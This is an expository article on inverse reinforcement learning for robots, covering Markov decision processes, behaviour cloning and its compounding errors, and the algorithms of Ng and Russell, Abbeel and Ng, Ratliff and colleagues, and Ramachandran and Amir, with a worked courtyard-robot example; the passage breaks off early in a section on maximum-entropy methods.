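# Inverse reinforcement learning and how robots learn rewards from human examples

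## The basic ideas of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, given a description of the environment or access to it. A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, and these numbers define what counts as doing a task well. In robotics, a person called the demonstrator usually shows the robot how to do something. A program uses the recorded examples, called demonstrations, to estimate the reward that the person seems to be pursuing, and the robot then pursues the same reward in places where nobody has shown it what to do. Control engineers call the problem inverse optimal control.

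The name makes sense only against ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour.

### A robot in a courtyard

Suppose a delivery robot has to get from a gate to a door on the far side of a courtyard with a lawn in the middle. It can take three routes. The short route takes 2 minutes and crosses the lawn once. The paved route takes 3 minutes and a detour takes 5, and both stay off the grass.

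The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. A state is a situation the robot can be in, here its position in the courtyard. The actions are the moves open to it. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, on wet grass a command to go straight might work nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot a little to the left. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If something from the past matters, such as how far the battery has run down, the designer has to include it in the state.

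A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, such as any of the three routes from gate to door.

Now suppose that the robot's owner sets a reward of −1 for every minute and −2 for every lawn crossing. (These numbers are invented for the arithmetic.) The short route earns −4 in total, the paved route −3 and the detour −5. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later, so that the total becomes

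r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 and one step per minute, the paved route earns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. A small γ makes the robot give little weight to later rewards, and any γ below 1 keeps the total finite in tasks that never end, as long as the individual rewards are bounded. Trips across the courtyard are short and always end at the door, so the rest of the example uses γ = 1.

The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the robot can expect from that state onwards if it follows the policy. A robot one minute along the paved route has a value of −2, and at the gate it had −3. The difference is the reward for the minute in between, and this relation holds in general. It is the Bellman equation, in which V is the value, s the present state, s′ the next one, a the action, R the reward and E the average over chance:

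V(s) = E[R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

The action with the highest immediate reward doesn't always lead to the state with the highest value. A step onto the lawn gives less reward than a step onto the paving, but it leads to a place nearer the door, where the value is higher. A good policy is based on both.

Reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The robot acts, observes the next state and the reward, adjusts its policy and tries again, without needing transition probabilities in advance. Gammelli and colleagues describe two difficulties with this approach. The robot must sometimes explore actions that look poor, or it might never discover the paved route. When the reward arrives late, such as a single penalty at the door, the robot must also work out which earlier move caused it. If the transition probabilities are available,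 a program can compute the best policy from the Bellman equation without any trials. Both methods solve the forward problem of finding the best policy for a given reward.

The best route depends on the exact numbers, which somebody has to supply. With a lawn penalty of −0.5 instead of −2, the short route earns −2.5 and becomes the best choice.

### Copying the actions

Behaviour cloning avoids the difficulty by doing without a reward. An engineer trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions, treating each recorded state as an input and the person's action there as the correct output. Learning requires no trial and error. A common training objective is to minimise the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs, where π(a | s) is the policy's probability for action a in state s. This makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible under the policy. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues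 (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, describe a well-known early case, the ALVINN project at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, in which a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to steer a vehicle from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels.

A cloned policy's small errors can grow because the robot's actions determine which states it meets next. A person who drives the robot along the paved route never ends up in the flower bed, so the recordings contain no example of getting out of one. When the cloned policy makes a small steering error, the robot moves slightly off the path into a state that is rarer in the data, and its next error is likely to be larger. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned grasp, after which the robot's camera shows scenes that no demonstration contained. Researchers call this mismatch between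 the demonstrations and what the robot encounters covariate shift, and they call the growth of the error compounding.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quantify the danger using a result that Ross and Bagnell had proved shortly before. Suppose that the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator visits, that the task lasts T steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Then the policy's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. One factor of T arises because a mistake can happen at any step, and the other because a single mistake can raise the cost of all the remaining steps. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 extra units of cost, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. In some tasks the extra cost does grow quadratically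 with T.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains. If the expert could recover quickly from any mistake, the extra cost then grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. The expert must stay available throughout training.

Later work has found cases where the error grows more slowly and cases where it grows faster. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the logarithmic objective above can avoid quadratic growth when the demonstrator acts deterministically and the class of policies considered contains the demonstrator's own. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall from the expert did not grow with the length of the task. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025)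 studied continuous actions, such as steering angles and motor torques, in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. They constructed tasks in which disturbances die away quickly by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable, but every smooth, deterministic imitator has an execution error exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than the error achievable on the expert's own states. This result is closer to the situation of most robots, whose actions are mostly continuous, but it is a worst case. It does not cover policies that commit to several actions at a time, and it no longer holds when the demonstrations spread widely enough over the possible states.

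Clones can also fail for reasons other than drift. People act partly from memory, while most cloned policies receive only the last camera frame or two. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared this cause with drift by training policies on data from scripted experts, some of which used only the present state and some of which also used the past. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, the choice between the two kinds of expert had a much larger effect than measures against compounding errors. Memory matters for reward inference too, because a Markov decision process describes a person's choices poorly if its states leave out what the person remembers.

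### Inferring the reward behind the actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person was trying to achieve from how they behaved. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave the classic reason for wanting this, which is that a reward can be hard to write down. A highway driver balances a safe following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Writing down a reward means putting a weight on each of these. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write down a reward for "driving well". The goal is easy to name in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but a learning program needs it as a function of the states. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward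 by hand until the robot behaves as they want. People teach a teenager to drive by demonstrating instead.

They preferred inferring a reward to copying a trajectory because traffic is different on every trip. Gammelli and colleagues make the same point with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy might reproduce the expert's right turn at a certain junction but have no guidance at a junction the expert never visited. A robot that has inferred a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can choose a route through streets that are new to it. It may also choose a different route from the expert's because its body is different.

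The benefit of inferring a reward depends on the robot knowing its environment or being able to act in it. A robot that knows the transition probabilities can work out how to return to the demonstrated path from a state that no demonstration contained. The exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to inverse reinforcement learning if the learner has only the recordings and cannot interact with the environment. Many methods must also solve the forward problem repeatedly while they search for the reward, and the same behaviour is usually compatible with many rewards, a difficulty that has existed since the inverse problem was first posed.

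### Features and feature counts

A reward that could be any function of the state would be hard to infer from a handful of examples. Abbeel and Ng therefore assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, the features. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w a list of weights, one for each feature, then

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

In the driving simulator, the features recorded which lane the car was in, or which side of the road it had driven off, and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The courtyard example has two features, minutes and lawn crossings, and their weights in the owner's invented reward are −1 and −2.

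Because the weights do not change along the way, they come out of the sum. The value of a policy π from the start is

E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π)

where sₜ is the state at step t and μ(π) is the list of expected feature totals under the policy, its feature counts. (Abbeel and Ng call them feature expectations.) For a single trajectory the feature counts are simply the totals: 3 minutes and 0 crossings for the paved route, hence a reward of 3 × (−1) + 0 × (−2) = −3. For a set of demonstrations one takes the average over the trajectories.

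If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with equal feature counts earn the same reward whatever the weights are. Feature counts are therefore a convenient summary of what a person did, but they leave out anything that isn't on the feature list. If a person avoids a paved route in the evening because it passes a bedroom window, and the only features are minutes and crossings, no choice of weights can express that. A designer could instead give every state and action its own feature, which allows any reward, but weights learned for the paving stones of one courtyard don't help in another.

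### Changing a reward without changing the best policy

Engineers who write rewards by hand often add hints to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. A careless hint changes the task. For example, if the robot gets −1 for each minute that passes and a hint adds +2 for each minute it spends on the paving, it earns more by circling the lawn forever than by arriving.

Potential shaping is a form of hint that avoids this. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, the potential, and adds the discounted change in it to the reward of each step from s to s′:

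R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed this transformation in 1999. Along a trajectory, each step adds the potential that the next step subtracts, so the added terms cancel and only the potentials at the two ends remain. If Φ is −3 at the gate and 0 at the door, each route gains 3, whatever the values in between. The totals −4, −3 and −5 become −1, 0 and −2, and the paved route is still the best. A robot that circles gains nothing from the added terms, because it returns to the same potential each time. The argument holds from every state and for any transition probabilities, provided that the potential is zero wherever the task ends.

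A person who acts optimally under R also acts optimally under R′, so someone inferring the reward from that behaviour alone cannot tell which of the two the person has.

### A model of imperfect choice

People do not always take the best option, and an inference method needs some account of how they fall short of it. If the method treated every demonstration as optimal, a single lapse could rule out the true reward. The usual account is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann-rational model, under which a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. For a trajectory τ with total reward R(τ),

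P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(R(τ′))

and the sum in Z runs over all the trajectories the person could have chosen. Z is the partition function, and its job is to make the probabilities add up to 1. Under the owner's invented reward the exponentials are about 0.018 for the short route, 0.050 for the paved route and 0.007 for the detour. They sum to 0.075, which gives probabilities of 24, 67 and 9 per cent.

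Only differences in reward affect the probabilities. The paved route is one unit better than the short one, so it is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, and the constant that potential shaping adds to every route cancels out. Scaling the reward changes these differences, so if the owner doubles both weights, the ranking of the routes stays the same but the probability of the paved route rises to 87 per cent. Many authors write exp(βR(τ)), where the separate number β represents how reliably the person chooses. With only two options in the sum, the same formula describes a person's choice between two behaviours, and methods that learn from comparisons use it in this form.

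The model assumes that people make mistakes less often, at one fixed rate, as the reward lost increases, and that they are aware of all the options. It fails for someone who takes the paved route out of habit, or who has never noticed the gap in the hedge where the short route begins. Osa and colleagues derive the same exponential form from the principle of maximum entropy, a rule for choosing among probability distributions that match given averages, but that derivation is not evidence about how people choose.

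### Ten demonstrations

Without the weights the owner made up, the robot does not know how its user weighs travel time against lawn crossings. The user drives it from the gate to the door ten times.

| Route | Minutes | Lawn crossings | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Paved | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Detour | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The ten trips took 2 + 8 × 3 + 5 = 31 minutes in total and crossed the lawn once, so the demonstrations' mean feature counts are 3.1 minutes and 0.1 crossings per trip.

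## The inverse problem and its first solutions, 1964 to 2007

The robot needs to find two weights, one for minutes and one for lawn crossings, that explain the user's ten trips across the courtyard. By 1964, control engineers had posed a similar problem that started from a machine's control law instead of a person's behaviour.

### From control theory to machine learning

A control law is a policy that sets a machine's input from its current state. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) stated the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. A performance index is a cost to be minimized, the opposite of a reward. Kalman gave a complete analysis for machines with a single input and linear dynamics that don't change over time, assuming a constant linear control law, measurable states and a quadratic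 cost.

For example, suppose the robot has drifted x metres from the centre line of the paved path, and at each step its controller moves it sideways by u = −x/2, which halves the error. Let the cost of each step be qx² + ru², where q is the weight on being off the line and r the weight on steering. Halving the error is optimal exactly when r = 2q. With q = 1 and r = 2, the total future cost from an error x is 2x², and u = −x/2 minimises 2u² + 2(x + u)². The control law therefore determines the ratio of the two weights but not their scale.

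Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if a quadratic cost may include a product of state and input, every linear system whose feedback depends only on the present state is optimal for some such cost. In the example, the cost (u + x/2)² is zero when the robot follows its law and positive when it departs from it. A similar cost can be written for any linear law, good or bad. So if the family of costs is wide enough, finding a cost that explains a controller is no evidence of what the controller is for.

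Russell (1998) posed the problem to machine-learning researchers in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In his version, as Ramachandran and Amir give it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), the observer must determine the reward that an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time in various circumstances, measurements of what it senses, and a model of the environment. This replaces Kalman's known control law with observations, which may be few and noisy. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, two of Russell's motives were that nobody can directly see the rewards of humans and animals, and that knowing the demonstrator's reward is a useful intermediate step towards learning to do the task. There was some reason to expect simple answers. Abbeel and Ng point to work in biomechanics, where Hogan had explained primate limb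 movements in 1984 by assuming that they minimise jerk, the rate of change of acceleration.

### When a policy is optimal

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) turned the question into one that a computer can solve. In the simplest setting, the number of states is finite, the reward R(s) depends only on the state, and the observer knows the person's whole policy.

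The argument starts from the Bellman equation. Let V be the value of each state when the person follows the policy, and let a₁ be the action that the policy prescribes in state s. A policy is optimal if and only if no single change of action, in any state, leads to something better. The immediate reward R(s) is the same whichever action the person takes, so it cancels, and only the next states matter:

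Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and every other action a

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ after action a, and the sums run over the possible next states. The values depend linearly on the rewards because V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and I is the identity matrix. Each condition is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and a reward explains the policy exactly when it satisfies all of them.

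A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequalities, because it makes both sides of each one zero. Any other constant reward also satisfies them, because it makes the two sides equal. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses the term degeneracy for the existence of a large set of rewards that make the observed policy optimal, and describes it as a key issue for every algorithm in the paper.

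Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards under which the person's policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. For each state, their algorithm takes the difference between the two sides of the inequality for the best alternative action, and it maximises the sum of these differences over all states. Doubling the rewards also doubles the differences, so the problem has no finite solution unless the size of each reward is limited. The algorithm also subtracts λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, where λ is a number the designer chooses. This penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states. The result is a linear programme, a problem of maximising a linear function under linear inequalities, which standard software solves efficiently.

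Take a stretch of the paved route with three states in a row: gate, path and door. At each step the robot can go forward or back, and a move off either end leaves it where it is. The person always goes forward, and γ is 0.9. With rewards G, P and D for the three states, the values are 10D at the door, P + 9D on the path and G + 0.9P + 8.1D at the gate. The differences are

- at the gate: 0.9D + 0.1P − G
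- on the path: 1.9D − 0.9P − G
- at the door: D − P

and they add up to 3.8D − 1.8P − 2G. If no reward may exceed 1 in size and λ is zero, the best choice is D = 1 and P = G = −1. With λ = 3, a reward on the path or at the gate costs more than it adds, so the answer becomes 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere, which is how most people would describe the task. With λ above 3.8, the penalty outweighs everything and the zero reward returns. The person's behaviour is the same in all three cases. The designer's λ determines which explanation comes out.

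For problems with too many states to list, Ng and Russell assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features. There may then be infinitely many inequalities, so the program checks only a sample of states. The features may also be too few for any weights to satisfy every inequality, so the objective allows violations but counts a negative difference double (Vaidyanath, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). A third algorithm needs only recorded trajectories. It estimates the person's feature counts, looks for weights under which the person does better than every policy found so far, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set and repeats. A lecturer at Brown University (2024) called the method not very practical or efficient but an important first step. The method contains most of the parts of the algorithm that followed in 2004.

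### What the courtyard leaves undetermined

Suppose the user of the delivery robot had taken the paved route on all ten trips. If m is the weight on minutes and c the weight on lawn crossings, the short route has a reward of 2m + c, the paved route 3m and the detour 5m. The paved route is at least as good as the detour if m ≤ 0, and at least as good as the short route if c ≤ m. Every pair (m, c) with c ≤ m ≤ 0 is therefore consistent with the user's choices, including (−1, −2), (−1, −100) and (0, 0).

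The difference matters when the robot moves to a second courtyard, where the paved route takes 6 minutes and a path over the lawn takes 2. The weights (−1, −2) give −6 for the paving and −4 for the lawn, so the robot crosses the lawn, while the weights (−1, −100) keep it on the paving. The robot could not have told the two apart from identical trips in the first courtyard, however many it saw. Later proofs, most of them since 2018, show how much ambiguity remains under each model of the demonstrator.

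The mixed record of one short trip, eight paved trips and one detour causes the opposite problem. If the person acts optimally, all three routes must be equally good, so 2m + c = 3m = 5m. The second equality requires m to be zero, so c must be zero too. Two unusual trips out of ten have ruled out every reward except the all-zero one, under which any behavior is optimal.

### Matching feature counts

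Abbeel and Ng avoided both problems by changing the goal. They looked for a policy that performs as well as the person under the person's unknown reward.

Their argument needs only the fact that the value of a policy is w · μ(π), the weights multiplied by the feature counts. Let μ_E be the person's feature counts, estimated by averaging over the demonstrations. If a policy's feature counts are within a distance ε of μ_E, the difference in total reward is

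|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

for all weights whose length ‖w‖ is at most 1. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a product of two lists of numbers never exceeds the product of their lengths. The algorithm brings the feature counts this close in rounds.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature counts.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the person beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t.
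3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, solve the forward problem for those weights, add the resulting policy and its feature counts to the list, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the same problem as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. One group contains only the person's feature counts, and the other contains those of all the policies found so far. The limit on the length of w makes the problem a quadratic programme, which is somewhat harder to solve than Ng and Russell's linear programme.

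When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list is at most ε worse than the person, whatever the true weights are. The algorithm doesn't identify which one, so the designer can look through the policies and pick one, or the program can compute the mixture of policies whose feature counts come closest to μ_E. To use a mixture, the robot draws one policy at random before it sets off and follows it to the end.

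The projection version does not need the quadratic programme. It keeps a single point μ̄, the feature counts of the current mixture, and uses the vector from μ̄ to μ_E as the weights. The best policy for those weights scores at least as high as the person, so its feature counts lie at least as far as μ_E in that direction. The algorithm then moves μ̄ to the point nearest μ_E on the line between μ̄ and the new policy's counts.

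In the courtyard, the person's counts are (3.1, 0.1). The robot starts with the detour, whose counts are (5, 0).

| Round | Weight on minutes | Weight on crossings | Best route | Distance from the person's counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.90 | 0.10 | Short | 1.90 |
| 2 | −0.16 | −0.48 | Paved | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.02 | Detour | 0.05 |

After the third round the distance is 0.02, and the mixture takes the short route 12 per cent of the time, the paved route 77 per cent and the detour 11 per cent, very close to the person's own 10, 80 and 10. Each round's weights are a poor guide to what the person wants, because they are directions in which to correct the mixture. The first round's weights put a small bonus on crossing the lawn, and the third round's put one on wasting time.

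Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward, and that its guarantees rest only on matching the feature counts. A mixture that matches the person's counts also matches their lapses, so it can earn less than the best policy would. Under the owner's invented weights of −1 and −2, the person's ten trips earn −3.3 on average, while a robot that always took the paved route would earn −3.

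Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after a limited number of rounds. For k features with values between 0 and 1, the number is at most of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

To be within ε of the person's performance with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k / δ)

demonstrations. Neither bound depends on the number of states, which is the advantage of describing a task by a few features. The second is far from economical, though. With two features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, it asks for about 7,000 demonstrations. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest error in the approximation.

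### The gridworld and the driving simulator

The experiments needed far fewer demonstrations than the bound. In the first, Abbeel and Ng used a 128 by 128 grid in which each attempted move had a 30 per cent chance of sending the agent in a random direction instead. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave each a reward with probability 0.1. The features recorded which region the agent was in. A simulated expert followed the optimal policy, and the learner received the expert's trajectories and the transition probabilities but no rewards.

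They compared the algorithm with three ways of copying the expert. The first repeated the expert's action in states the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. The other two worked region by region. One chose actions with the same frequencies as the expert in that region, and the other always took the expert's most common action there. Over 20 random grids, the algorithm came close to the expert after only a few trajectories, far fewer than the first copying method needed. The region-by-region methods never caught up, because a single rule for a whole region is too crude. When the algorithm was given the regions with rewards in advance, it needed even fewer trajectories.

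The comparison favoured the reward-based learner. It had an exact model of the grid, which the copiers did not use, and the true reward was defined as a weighted sum of the learner's features. The expert also made no mistakes. The result shows how much a learner can gain from a correct model of the environment and the right features, but it provides less evidence about what happens without them.

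In the driving experiment, one of the authors demonstrated five driving styles in a simulated car, for two minutes each. The car travelled down a three-lane highway at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It could steer into any lane or off the road on either side, but it could not brake. The algorithm used fifteen lane and distance features, and after 30 rounds the researchers inspected the policies and picked one for each style.

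| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.00% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.67% | 13.32% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.00% | 5.69% | 0.108 |
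| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.00% | 5.42% | 0.009 |

In every style the learned policy looked like the demonstrated one, though the match was closer for some features than others. The nasty driver, for example, spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, and the learned policy 32 per cent. The weights make intuitive sense, penalising collisions in the careful styles and rewarding them in the aggressive ones, but Abbeel and Ng note that their theory gives no guarantee about any weights. They also could not score the policies against a true reward, since nobody had written one down. Choosing a policy by inspection also requires a person who can recognise good driving.

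### Choosing by margin

A robot that has to plan in new places needs a single reward, and feature matching doesn't supply one. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from 2008, selects the highest-entropy distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrated feature counts. Of two earlier rules, one uses a margin and the other a prior distribution.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, worked on mobile robots that drive outdoors. Their perception software maps features such as slope, elevation and vegetation, and a planner searches a map of costs for the lowest-cost path. Engineers had usually translated features into costs by hand. Ratliff and colleagues learned the translation from example paths a person had drawn on maps.

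Their method requires the demonstrated path to beat every alternative, and to beat bad alternatives by more than slightly different ones. A loss function L(y) measures how much a path y differs from the demonstrated path, for example by counting the places on y that the person did not visit. With f for a path's feature counts, the requirement is

w · f(demonstrated) + ζ ≥ w · f(y) + L(y), for every path y

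The slack ζ ≥ 0 allows a constraint to be violated, but adds a penalty. The method chooses small weights that keep the total penalty low. The zero reward no longer satisfies the constraints without slack, because it would need 0 ≥ L(y).

In the courtyard, suppose the person demonstrates the paved route and the designer assigns a loss of 1 for each minute on a different route. The short route then has a loss of 2 and the detour a loss of 5. The smallest weights that satisfy the requirement without slack are −2.5 per minute and −4.5 per crossing, so one crossing is as bad as 1.8 extra minutes. With a flat loss of 1 for any other route, the weights would be −0.5 and −1.5, and one crossing would be as bad as 3 extra minutes. The margin selects one explanation from infinitely many, but the same demonstration gives different trade-offs between time and grass depending on the loss the designer chooses.

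To find the weights on large maps, Ratliff and colleagues used the subgradient method, a version of gradient descent for functions with corners. In each round, the program adds the loss to the current reward, which makes places away from the demonstrated path look better than they are, and runs an ordinary planner on the result. It then shifts the weights towards the feature counts of the demonstrated path and away from those of the planner's path, and shrinks them a little. Starting from zero weights in the courtyard, the planner picks the detour, which has the largest loss, and the correction penalises minutes. With a step size of 1, the planner then picks the short route, and the next correction penalises crossings. Each round takes one run of a fast planner per map, so the method can handle maps too large for general quadratic-programming software. With a constant step size it quickly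 gets close to the best weights, and with shrinking steps it reaches them, but slowly.

Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on overhead images. From one example path that followed a road, it learned to follow roads in a part of the map it had not seen, and from one that kept to the trees, it learned to hide among them. On a second map, made from a helicopter's laser scans, the learned paths avoided buildings and grass and mostly agreed with the teacher's. They also trained a classifier to copy the teacher's next move. It was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its paths were poor. This is to be expected, because if errors are independent, even 85 per cent accuracy gives only a one in five chance of ten correct moves in a row. Costs based on a person's labels for good and bad terrain did better than the classifier but worse than maximum margin planning, even though the labeller had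 already seen the learned cost maps. Much of the evidence is a handful of pictures, along with one comparison of loss on unseen terrain.

Ratliff and colleagues describe the method as a way to reproduce behaviour, with the planner giving the output its structure. It does not assume that a true reward exists. It works best when the teacher is consistent. In the courtyard example, no weights can satisfy the requirement for all ten trips, because the eight paved trips require the paved route to beat the short one by a margin and the one short trip requires the reverse. The slack absorbs this conflict but does not explain why a person would sometimes choose the less attractive option. The costs are also limited to weighted sums of the available features. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) relaxed this limit by using simple classifiers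 to build new features during learning, and applied the method to outdoor navigation and legged robots.

### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir argued that a typical problem has too little information for a single answer. They computed a probability distribution over rewards instead, which requires a model of how likely each action is under each reward. Theirs is the noisily rational model applied one action at a time:

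P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(αQ*(s, a′))

Q*(s, a) is the total reward that the person can expect by taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person, and α is another name for the reliability β. The model treats the person's actions as independent given the state, so their probabilities multiply. Bayes' theorem combines the product with a prior, the probability that each reward had before anyone saw the demonstrations:

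P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

The ten trips no longer force the reward to zero, because the detour counts as a lapse whose probability depends on the reward. Suppose the three routes are three actions at the gate, α is 1, and three candidate rewards have equal prior probability: the owner's weights (−1, −2), the weights (−1, −0.5), which make the short route best, and (0, 0). The owner's weights make the observed trips about 50 times as probable as the zero reward does, and about 106 times as probable as (−1, −0.5) does. After the ten trips, the owner's weights have a probability of 97 per cent, the zero reward 2 per cent and (−1, −0.5) 1 per cent.

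The denominator in the formula depends on the reward, so a program based on the model has to compute it for every candidate. The posterior that Ramachandran and Amir print drops it, as though it were a constant. In the courtyard, that would leave only the exponential of the total reward. The total is −33 under the owner's weights and 0 under the zero reward, so the zero reward would score higher by a factor of e³³.

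When several rewards explain the demonstrations equally well, the prior determines which is most probable. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior if the designer has no opinion about the rewards, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior if most states probably have negligible rewards, and a prior with peaks at low and high values for tasks with a few goals. They also proved that Ng and Russell's linear programme is a special case of their method. It returns the most probable reward when the prior is Laplacian and the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The programme's penalty on large rewards is therefore equivalent to assuming that rewards are usually small.

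Acting on a whole distribution of rewards turns out to be simple. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so the policy with the highest expected value is the best policy for the average reward. Finding that average is the hard part, because the distribution has no convenient formula. Ramachandran and Amir estimated it by sampling, with an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

1. Start from a random reward, a list with one number per state, and compute its best policy.
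2. Propose a neighbouring reward, which differs by a small step.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposal. If it isn't, repair it, which usually takes only a few steps because the two rewards are so similar.
4. Move to the proposal if it is more probable. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Repeat many times and average the rewards visited.

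Ramachandran and Amir proved that with a uniform prior the samples converge after a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof uses the version of the posterior without the denominator, and it requires the largest allowed reward to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of states. They consider this harmless, since rescaling a reward does not change the best policy. With α fixed, however, the model treats a person with such small rewards as choosing almost at random, so the guarantee covers the cases in which each action carries little information.

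Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on simulated demonstrators. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, one demonstrator was a reinforcement learner stopped before it had fully learned, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less reward. In simulated adventure games, a prior under which similar situations tend to have related rewards improved the estimates further. Neither experiment used human demonstrators, who may change their approach halfway through a task, whereas the method assumes a fixed policy. Ramachandran and Amir also left open how well the inferred reward would hold up if the learner's environment worked differently from the demonstrator's.

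An average of rewards can mislead when the distribution has several peaks. If half the probability lies on a user who wants to keep off the lawn and half on one who wants to cross it, the average describes a user who doesn't care, and few such users may exist. Sampling rewards also takes a lot of computation, because each candidate requires solving a forward problem and the number of samples grows with the number of states. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces the computation by sampling the values of actions and calculating the rewards from them, which is much simpler than solving the forward problem. Its sampler scaled better than PolicyWalk on problems with discrete states and was the first of its kind to handle continuous states.

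## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, 2008 to 2010

Many policies can match the demonstrator's feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm returns whichever mixture of policies its rounds produce. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses, from the distributions over trajectories that match those counts, the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability most evenly. The method produces one reward and one stochastic policy instead of a mixture.

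### The least committed distribution

The entropy of a distribution P over trajectories is

H(P) = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

The entropy of a distribution over trajectories is zero when one trajectory is certain and largest when all are equally probable. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed that someone who knows only some averages of a distribution should assume the highest-entropy distribution that matches them, because any other choice adds a preference that the averages do not support.

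*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on taxi drivers, shows why such a rule is needed, using the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by having the driver avoid interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and on that trip drive in circles for 136 miles and cross 12 bridges. That distribution has very low entropy, while the maximum-entropy distribution spreads the interstate miles and bridges over many trips.

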